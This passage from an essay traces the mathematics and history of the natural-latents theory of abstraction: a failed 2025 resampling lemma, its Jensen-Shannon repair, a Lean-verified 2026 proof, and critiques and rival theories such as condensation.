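The proof splits D(P‖R) into D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). S and R come from P and Q by the same averaging over X₁, which can't increase divergence, so D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q). But every divergence in the result is an average under P, the original distribution. The August proof needed a bound on the divergence between Q and R averaged under Q, which the theorem doesn't provide.

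On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a replacement for the lemma, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖(U+V)/2) + ½ D(V‖(U+V)/2)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between U and V, then draws a sample from the one chosen. JS(U‖V) is the information the sample gives about the toss, so it is never more than one bit. It is also symmetric, and its square root is a distance, so the distance from U to V is never more than the distance from U to a third distribution plus the distance from there to V. The KL divergence has none of these properties.

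Let ε₁ be the JS error of the condition that X₁ alone is enough to predict Λ, ε₂ the same for X₂, and ε_med the mediation error. Let Γ be a new latent drawn from P(Λ|X₁). Then Γ has no error on the condition for X₁, and its other errors satisfy

ε₂(Γ) ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

ε_med(Γ) ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)²

Both are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med). If all three original errors equal ε, the sharper bounds give 9ε, the same figure as in the failed lemma, and for a similar reason. The error ε₂(Γ) is the JS divergence between Q and R, and a path from Q to P to S to R connects them. The first leg has length √ε₁ and the second √ε₂. The third is at most √ε₁, again because averaging can't increase the distance between distributions. The bound for mediation uses a similar path. The failed proof also needed a true distance but could get one only by assuming that all the errors were tiny, whereas the square root of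 JS divergence is always a distance.

In the example with the rare case, resampling raises the JS error from 0.31 to 0.56 millionths of a bit, a factor of 1.8. That factor stays the same as the case becomes rarer, because a surprise counts for at most one bit in the JS divergence, rather than 19. Lorell tested the bounds on systems of three binary variables, using random distributions and a search for violations, and they held. The tests were a sensible precaution after what had happened in August, though the proof is also short enough to check by hand.

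Lorell wasn't sure whether the whole theory should switch to the new measure. One reader defended the KL divergence, saying its asymmetry is meaningful because it measures the loss from using a false model when another one is true. Another thought the theory should measure exactly this loss, because minds would tend to avoid models that predict badly. The JS divergence also has a mathematical drawback. Suppose the latent is a random message of a million bits, and one part of the data contains the whole message except for one time in a thousand, when it contains nothing about the message. The JS error is at most a thousandth of a bit, but the part leaves about a thousand bits of uncertainty about the message on average. A small JS error therefore doesn't make one latent nearly a function of another in the sense of the September paper.

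For the same reason, Lorell's theorem couldn't restore the August proof, whose optimisation step uses KL errors. That step also has a separate flaw. A counterexample uses two fair coins, X₁ and X₂, that match 90 percent of the time, and a latent Λ′ that copies X₂ with a 5 percent chance of error. Λ′ depends on X₂ alone, so one redundancy error is zero. The other is 0.30 bits, and the mediation error is 0.12 bits. If the step were valid, some function of X₂ would do at least as well on all three errors. But X₂ has only two values, so the only candidates are X₂ itself, which has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, and a constant, which has a mediation error of 0.53 bits.

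The mistake is the assumption that a Pareto-optimal latent always minimises some weighted sum of the errors. If the latent depends on X₂ alone, one error is zero. Letting the latent depend slightly on X₁ as well raises that error only in proportion to the square of the change, while the other errors can fall in direct proportion to the change. Whatever the weight on the error that was zero, a small enough change then lowers the weighted sum, so the original latent does not minimise it. The August paper reported a sign of this problem. Many of its numerically optimised latents lacked the structure that the proof relied on, and the paper attributed the difference to the resampling.

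### The proof of August 2026

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original conjecture, which uses KL errors. In November 2025, *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reported some early results. One was that any latent that is a function of the data has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂), because once one part is known, any remaining uncertainty about the latent comes from the other part. On its own, this is useful only when the parts nearly determine each other. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported more partial progress on 8 January 2026.

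Lorell announced a new proof on 11 August 2026, and a note at the top of the August 2025 post now points to it. The theorem concerns any two variables X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values. It says that there is a constant C, the same for every distribution, such that for any latent Λ there is a function Γ of the data with

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ]

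The theorem bounds the total error of Γ under the deterministic conditions by C times the total error of Λ under the stochastic conditions. Both errors are measured in KL divergence, so the theorem fits the September paper without changing the error measure. Lorell's proof gives C = 1771, much worse than the constant of 9 from a year earlier.

Instead of repairing the old argument, Lorell spent about a month trying ways to have large language models write the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small, trusted program checks every step. He published the Lean code without a prose version, joking that the proof was unfit for humans, and admitted that he hadn't studied its internals closely. So Lean had verified the theorem before anyone could explain why it was true, whereas the August 2025 proof had a clear explanation but didn't work.

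A checker of this kind confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement is the intended one, and readers raised this concern at once. One of them had already written the conjecture in Lean, independently, before the announcement and without AI. That reader connected Lorell's proof to this version with a little extra code and ran the result through a stricter checking tool. Another read the main statement and its definitions and found that they expressed the conjecture correctly. This is considerably better checking than the 2025 proof received, and it makes an error in the theorem itself unlikely.

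A smaller constant makes the theorem useful more often. A latent that contains no information always has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), so the theorem gives a new result only when the total error of Λ is less than I(X₁;X₂)/C. If the two variables share one bit, the total error must be below about 0.0006 bits when C = 1771. Readers, most of them also working with language models, lowered the constant to 698, then 517, then 96. Another Lean proof, combining several people's work, lowered it below 7, which allows a total error of up to 0.14 bits in the same example.

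The constant can't come down much further. For the two coins that match 90 percent of the time, the best stochastic latent, a hidden bit that each coin copies imperfectly, has a total error of 0.34 bits, while the best deterministic one has 0.47, about 1.4 times as much. Lorell's computer searches had suggested that the true constant was about 1.84. Readers then found distributions that need a larger one, and a computer-assisted proof, this one not in Lean, showed that the constant is greater than 2. Numerical experiments had supported the guess that a factor of two is always enough since October 2025, but it was slightly wrong. Lorell hopes that a proof close to the true value will also explain the result, since a loose bound can come from an argument that has little to do with the structure of the problem.

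The theorem limits only the total of the three errors. One contributor wanted to keep the mediation error fixed and limit the redundancy errors separately, but a commenter's AI model worked out that this is impossible. In the two-coin example, let Λ be the first coin's face one time in a hundred and blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, slightly below the 0.531 bits of a constant latent, and its redundancy errors total only 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent with a mediation error of at most 0.526 bits can't be constant, and every non-constant function of the two coins has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. The noisy latent does better because it can mix the constant latent with the first coin's face in any proportion, which a deterministic latent can't do. The counterexample no longer works if one accepts a slightly larger mediation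 error, because the constant latent then qualifies.

The August 2026 result covers two observed variables. A reader has since used a language model to write a Lean proof for any number of variables, with a bound that depends on that number. The proof at first covered only redundancy with one part left out, and later additions extended it to strong latents.

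## What the record implies for the present theorems

Wentworth and his collaborators made the claims below between 2020 and 2025. Each one either turned out to be false or stopped being central to the theory.

| Claim | Year | Still true? | Why it lost its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abstraction is the distribution of distant variables given nearby ones | 2020 | A definition | Intractable to compute |
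| Linear approximations will reveal the abstractions of realistic systems | 2021 | No | False for chaotic systems |
| Only conserved information travels for ever (Telephone Theorem) | 2021 | Yes | Weaker than advertised: no limit on the size of the summary |
| Small summaries imply exponential families (generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois) | 2021 | Yes | Unclear relevance to abstraction |
| Abstractions are what survives resampling | 2022 | A definition | Superseded by natural latents, which allow errors |
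| Distant parts are independent given the redundant information | 2022 | Unproved | The proof used a false step |
| Abstractions have the maximum-entropy form | 2022 | Unproved | The proof used the same false step |
| Abstractions are minimal latents | 2022 | A definition | Superseded by natural latents, which allow errors |
| A resampled network's starting state makes distant parts independent (Lightcone Theorem) | 2023 | Yes | Weaker than needed: the latent is as large as the system |
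| Noisy natural latents translate between agents, up to noise | 2023 | Yes | Weaker than wanted: a stricter definition gives a cleaner guarantee |
| Resampling a latent multiplies its KL errors by at most nine | 2025 | No | False for any constant |

Two of the eleven claims are false, and two more no longer have valid proofs. Four are correct theorems. The other three are definitions, which can't be false but can be useless, either because nobody can compute them or because they identify no abstractions in ordinary finite systems.

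A theorem can therefore last by staying true or by staying central, meaning that researchers still use it to explain what an abstraction is. The Telephone Theorem has a better proof now than it had in 2021, but Wentworth no longer defines abstractions by it. The conjecture that noisy natural latents imply deterministic ones lost its proof in October 2025 but remained central, and Lorell proved it in August 2026. There is little doubt that the present theorems are correct, but we can't infer much from that about how long natural latents will remain the standard definition.

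### Will natural latents be replaced too?

No formalism before natural latents stayed central for more than about two years. Redundant information replaced information at a distance in February 2022, minimal latents followed that December, and natural latents arrived a year later. Wentworth's assessments of the theory were unreliable throughout, whether optimistic or pessimistic. By March 2023 he had described the core theory as "80% nailed down", but by the end of the year he was using a new definition. He announced a proof of the maximum-entropy form in 2022 and, with Lorell, a proof about noisy latents in 2025. He planned to build on both proofs, and both were wrong. In October 2025 he and Lorell gave an 80 percent chance that the false lemma was fatal to much of their theory, but ten months later Lorell had proved the result they had needed the lemma for.

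Nobody has refuted a theorem in this line of work after other people had checked a complete proof of it. The theory has also dropped assumptions over time. It no longer needs a neighbourhood, a sequence of Markov blankets, an infinite system or exact independence, and the deterministic theorem of 2025 doesn't need the two agents' latents to be independent given the data. The theory's central result, that a mediator determines every redund, can be proved in a few lines. Others have rederived it in terms of information theory, and the same steps work almost unchanged with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

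The first of these arguments for stability is weaker than it sounds, because a correctly checked proof can't fail. A fairer test is how often announced proofs survive checking, and that record is poor. The argument about assumptions also needs qualifying, because some assumptions about the world have become assumptions about the agents observing it. The Telephone Theorem assumed nothing about agents, whereas the 2025 theorem assumes that two agents make identical predictions and divide the data into the same parts.

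The timing of the changes provides a rough check on both arguments. From 2020 to the end of 2023, Wentworth changed the central formalism about once a year. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none between the end of 2023 and October 2026 would be only 6 percent, which suggests that the theory has settled. But if the move from noisy to deterministic latents counts as a change, the chance of seeing at most one is about 23 percent, which is not remarkable.

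Four or five events can't support a much stronger conclusion than that, and they aren't independent, because they reflect the judgement of one main author. The formalism could also look stable because few people are trying to replace it. One of the 2023 critics later wrote that researchers seemed to discuss natural abstractions much less than they had at the time of the critique.

A better reason to expect stability is that the theorem on translation runs in both directions. Earlier definitions were plausible guesses about what an abstraction should be, and they could always be improved. Wentworth and Lorell instead require that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, and show that natural latents, and only natural latents, meet this requirement. Any other definition that meets it must pick out the same latents, so a successor would have to change the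 requirement.

The result depends on the assumption, which readers of the paper pointed out, that Alice's latent is itself a mediator. Without it, a constant would also qualify, since everyone's latent determines a constant, and so would any other redund, such as a bit that records whether a gas is hotter than 50°C. Many everyday words, including "hot", may be redunds that explain only part of what the observations have in common. The theorem guarantees that such redunds translate too, but it gives no reason to expect a word to correspond to the natural latent rather than to a coarser piece of it.

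### Adding rigour early or late

The failed proofs bear on a dispute about method. In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner asked Wentworth to state his claims more precisely once he had introduced an idea, as is the norm in most sciences. They did not object to one person having ideas and another proving them, but they pointed out that others had not done their share. The resampling argument still had no full proof, and the Telephone Theorem and the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem had each gone about a year and a half without one.

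Wentworth thought proof sketches were enough until he knew the right formalism. He said academic researchers have an incentive to add an arbitrary formal setting so they can present a complete proof, even if the setting matches reality badly. That makes the work easier to defend but doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth. He wanted to find the right pieces quickly, and he saw little value in helping people find mistakes where he already doubted the formalism.

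Jenner agreed that formalising the wrong setting doesn't help much, and admitted that he had put things in his own papers only to make them defensible. But he thought the best level of precision for finding the truth was higher than Wentworth did. He wrote that obsessing over precision can lead people to the wrong questions, but that they can also spend years on important questions without reaching any concrete result.

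Later events support Wentworth on one point. By the time the full proof of the Telephone Theorem appeared, he had been working with redundancy for thirteen months, so an earlier proof would have perfected a theorem he was about to leave behind. But imprecise errors also lasted longer. Wentworth sketched the false factorization claim in February 2022, was still building on it that December, and had given it up by March 2023. The lemma of August 2025 was also wrong, but it included an exact number that Gillen and Harwood could test by computer, and it lasted eight weeks. Precision didn't prevent the mistake but made it easier to find, which matters even to someone who cares only about the truth.

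### Agents who predict differently

The 2025 theorem requires Alice and Bob to assign exactly the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. Suppose Alice believes that a person's birth month and temperament both reveal whether the person is a "fiery" or a "watery" type. Under her probabilities, the type is a natural latent. Bob has checked the data and knows that birth month and temperament are independent, so his latent can be empty, with nothing that corresponds to Alice's types.

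Nobody would want a theorem that guaranteed a translation for Alice's types, but good theories also disagree slightly, and that is a bigger problem. Wentworth and Lorell ask how a scientist could make sure that a concept will carry over to future theories, as Newtonian gravity carries over to general relativity. They answer that it will if the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world and the concept is a natural latent over them. But Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the orbit of Mercury differ by 43 arcseconds per century. The assumption that the two theories agree therefore holds only approximately in the paper's own example, and the tiny-mixtures result of 2024 shows that approximate agreement isn't always enough.

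A reader of the paper pointed out that if the theorems held under approximate agreement, a superintelligent system only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world would need concepts for that part that contain approximate versions of the human concepts. Wentworth replied that the theorems do not always hold when agreement is only approximate, but that a version based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction does. That theory weighs hypotheses by the length of the computer programs that express them.

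Such a version depends on the data, not on anyone's probabilities. In the tiny-mixtures example, Alice thinks a communication line works and Bob thinks it is broken. Once they have an input and an output, either the two strings match, and a short program turns one into the other, or they don't. The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, so the agents can't disagree by much about how much the strings share. But no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every string, so this robust version is also the hardest to apply.

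### Concepts that are costly to translate

Two latents can contain the same information even when nobody can feasibly compute one from the other. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this objection in 2023, and it applies in full to the present theorems. Their example was a one-way permutation, a function that rearranges a set of strings and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The mutual information between a string and its output is as high as it can be, since each determines the other, but someone who has only the output can't feasibly recover the original string.

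Let R be a random string of 256 bits, and let X₁ and X₂ each consist of R and some unrelated noise. Alice's latent is R and Bob's is f(R). Both are exact natural latents, because X₁ and X₂ each determine both latents and are independent given either one. By the theorem, each latent is a function of the other. Alice can compute f(R) from R almost instantly, but to recover R, Bob would have to try strings until one matched, and there are about 10⁷⁷ of them. A computer that tried a billion billion strings a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

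This matters because people want translations they can carry out. An AI system whose concepts were equivalent to human ones only in Bob's sense would be no easier to inspect than one with entirely alien concepts. The critics mentioned a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation, but it would not be a simple substitute. For an observer with limited computing power, processing can create usable information, as decrypting a file does. The data processing inequality then fails, and the proofs can't rely on the usual rules of entropy.

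The theory already contains a partial answer, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent has a generative model, which describes how the latent gives rise to the data. Suppose Bob can use his latent to generate a simulated X₁ with little computation, and Alice has a rule for reading R from a real X₁ that also takes little computation. Applying her rule to Bob's simulated X₁ gives R, because Bob's latent leaves no other possibility. If his latent, M, leaves a little uncertainty about R, the result will be wrong with a probability of at most 0.7 times H(R|M) in bits. The method fails in the example with the shuffled string because Bob can't generate a simulated X₁ without first finding R, even though his latent explains the data in principle.

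The objection is therefore strongest against systems that recognise things but can't generate them, such as a network that only sorts images into categories. In other systems, someone still has to find the latent inside the system and get the system to generate data from it. Wentworth was working on representation in early 2023, but the definition he and Lorell published at the end of that year measures only information, as does the 2025 paper.

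### How much the errors matter

Wentworth and Lorell write that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate, so the value of the theorems depends on the size of the errors.

Errors that are harmless for one concept can add up. Suppose Bob's latent leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty about each of a hundred of Alice's concepts. A translation of any one concept will be wrong at most 2.5 percent of the time. But if every concept reaches that limit and the mistakes are independent, all hundred translations will be right only 8 percent of the time. The theorem that turns noisy latents into deterministic ones also increases the error bound, by a factor of just under 7 in the best version that readers have verified in Lean. A noisy latent with a total error of 0.05 bits therefore guarantees a deterministic one with a total error of at most about 0.35 bits, which is useless if the two parts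 share less information than that.

If the errors in most real systems turn out to be too large for the bounds to be informative, the theorems will still be true but will have little use. There would then be a good case for replacing natural latents with a rival definition that has smaller errors for the same systems.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has proposed a competing theory of concepts called condensation. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to. The clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

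Suppose the guests ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. If each notebook has its own chapter on differential equations, the clerk carries the same material twice for a guest who asks about both subjects. Putting the chapter in a third notebook with both tags avoids this, so the arrangement rewards the manager for finding what different subjects have in common. Ordinary data compression doesn't, because it aims only to make the whole text as short as possible, and one usually has to unpack the result completely before looking anything up.

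In the mathematical version, the questions become variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which Eisenstat calls the given variables, and the notebooks become latent variables. There can be one latent Y_A for each group A of given variables, and anyone must be able to reconstruct each given variable from the latents that contribute to it. The cost of answering a set of questions B is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose groups contain A and more)

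where the sum runs over every group A that overlaps with B. The cost can never be less than H(X_B), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set of questions.

With two given variables, this comes to almost the same thing as a deterministic natural latent. Put a latent Λ in the notebook with both tags, and leave the rest of X₁ and X₂ in notebooks of their own. The costs then exceed the minimum by

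- H(Λ|X₁) for a guest who asks only about X₁,
- H(Λ|X₂) for a guest who asks only about X₂, and
- I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂) for a guest who asks about both.

These are the two redundancy errors and the mediation error, plus a term no larger than either redundancy error. Latents that are good by one definition are therefore good by the other.

The theories differ when there are more variables. Take two oaks and two pines. General facts about trees don't make the four independent, because the oaks have more in common than that. A latent that also contained the facts about oaks and the facts about pines would make them independent, but nobody can learn about oaks from a pine, so it would fail the strong form of redundancy. The weaker form, which leaves out one tree at a time, allows this latent, since at least one oak and one pine always remain. But that latent combines everything that any of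 the trees share. Condensation puts the facts about trees, oaks and pines into three separate latents. In 2022 Wentworth tried to make room for species by allowing exceptions to his definition of minimal latents, and in 2023 he described splitting a collection of abstractions into separate concepts as another part of the theory. Condensation covers both species and the splitting in a single definition.

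Eisenstat also proved a counterpart to the theorem on translation. If two people condense the same variables perfectly, the latent for any group of variables and the latents above it together contain the same information for both people. If their condensations are only nearly perfect, the correspondence holds approximately. *Elementary Condensation* (2026) describes the theory as a different formalization that reaches a conclusion similar to Wentworth's, that structure in the data limits what any good representation can look like.

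Some systems have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation. Suppose you toss two coins and set a third to heads if they match and tails if they don't. Any two of the coins are independent, so a perfect condensation can't put anything in a notebook with more than one tag. But with a separate notebook for each coin, a guest who asks about all three has to read three bits, while the coins contain only two bits between them. The state of all three coins is still an exact natural latent of the weaker kind, because any two coins reveal the third.

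Demski also finds the rules of the information desk artificial. The results depend on the assumptions that guests may ask several questions at once and that the clerk fetches every relevant notebook. If the clerk could instead follow instructions about what to fetch, the most efficient arrangement would be a separate compressed answer for every possible request, with no shared concepts. He suggests that a better theory might weigh the resources needed to store information against those needed to retrieve it. Like natural latents, condensation doesn't account for how much computation is needed, so the objection about shuffled strings applies to it too. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) notes that both theories also assume the agents already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, so condensation doesn't resolve the problem of who chooses the variables.

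According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain what agents have in common without supposing this. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since it too gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct.

Condensation is the clearest example of how natural latents could lose their central place without any theorem becoming false. If researchers came to prefer condensation, the 2025 theorems would remain as the single-latent case, and their short proof would still be useful. This change would be much less disruptive than the one in 2023, when natural latents replaced minimal latents after the argument that minimal latents exist had failed.

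### Do different goals lead to different concepts?

The theorem on translation applies to agents that use mediators, but it doesn't show that agents will use natural latents. For that, Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitive arguments rather than a theorem about what learning produces. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts one thing from another through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redund, so a system that mustn't depend on any single input should tend to keep track of it.

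Harwood, who later helped to find the counterexample to the lemma, challenged the wider hypothesis in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He argued that when two minds share concepts, it is almost always because they have similar senses, surroundings, goals and pressure to economise. If the hypothesis holds only for minds alike in all these ways, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

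His main example is a game on a 6 by 6 grid of pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor around and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. One system scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner square. If both have to keep their programs short, Harwood expects the first to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to form "rim" and "middle". The systems differ only in their goals. A system with unlimited memory might form no concepts at all, since it could store the right move for every pixel.

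Wentworth agreed that the surroundings have to be similar. He thought that different senses matter less as minds become more capable, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but have found concepts for both. He did not accept the other two conditions. If systems under different pressures and with different goals failed to converge, he wrote, that would be one of the most canonical ways to falsify the hypothesis. He added that the pressures and goals must reward fairly general abilities and that the systems must acquire them. He argued that a mind could avoid natural abstractions only by using enormous amounts of computation or data, or by being wrong. A weaker agent would use only some of the natural abstractions, but they would come from the same discrete set, so he would not expect a continuous range of concepts between agents.

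In Harwood's game, the pixels start out random and independent, so under the definition of natural latents the empty latent is exactly natural, and neither "top half" nor "rim" is a natural latent of the board. Those concepts come from the scoring rules, as Harwood says. One reader replied that if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. The definition partly supports this. Someone who sees only finished boards, without knowing which system played, can identify the player from either the left half or the right half of a board, so the player's identity is an exact natural latent.

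The game shows that a concept can be useful to an agent without being a natural latent of anything the agent observes. It is too simple to refute the hypothesis, though, because it doesn't reward general abilities. Wentworth's proviso also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since one can always say that a system that failed to converge wasn't general enough. Harwood reported a suggestion by Alex Altair that would make testing easier. One could measure how different two goals must be before the resulting concepts differ a lot, and the hypothesis would predict that small differences in goals have small effects.

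### What experiments have found

Wentworth's simulation of 50,000 linear variables worked in 2021, but chaos stopped him from extending it. In the summer of 2022 he used the idea of information at a distance to run fairly simple checks on neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. His and Jeffery Andrade's attempts to compute abstractions in the Game of Life had mostly failed by the end of that year.

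Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that nobody had run a major test almost two years after a project meant to make tests possible. They pointed out that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already collecting evidence about convergence without the theory. Wentworth replied that he ran experiments when he could learn something about the right answers from them. In his view, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing for exactly the details he was still working out.

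The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Different networks trained on images often develop similar components, and Wentworth has pointed to image generators that contain a recognisable representation of trees. In 2024 Huh and colleagues argued that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared model of reality. But in 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on a simple algebraic task and found that the networks differed in which representations they learned and in what order, even with the same design and the same sequence of data. These results concern whether networks share concepts. Testing the formalism would also require checking whether the shared concepts are natural latents, by measuring how well they satisfy mediation and redundancy.

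Shallow Review's *Natural Abstractions* lists eight recent outputs for the field, most of them theoretical. The September 2025 paper computes the errors for one example, the coin flipped in two batches of 1,000. Work on the conjecture up to August 2026 was about proofs. When a reader of the 2025 paper asked about applications to AI safety, Wentworth answered that anyone who tried to apply the theory directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions and much else. He and Lorell planned to work out the core theory of agency first and then look for a way to put it into practice.
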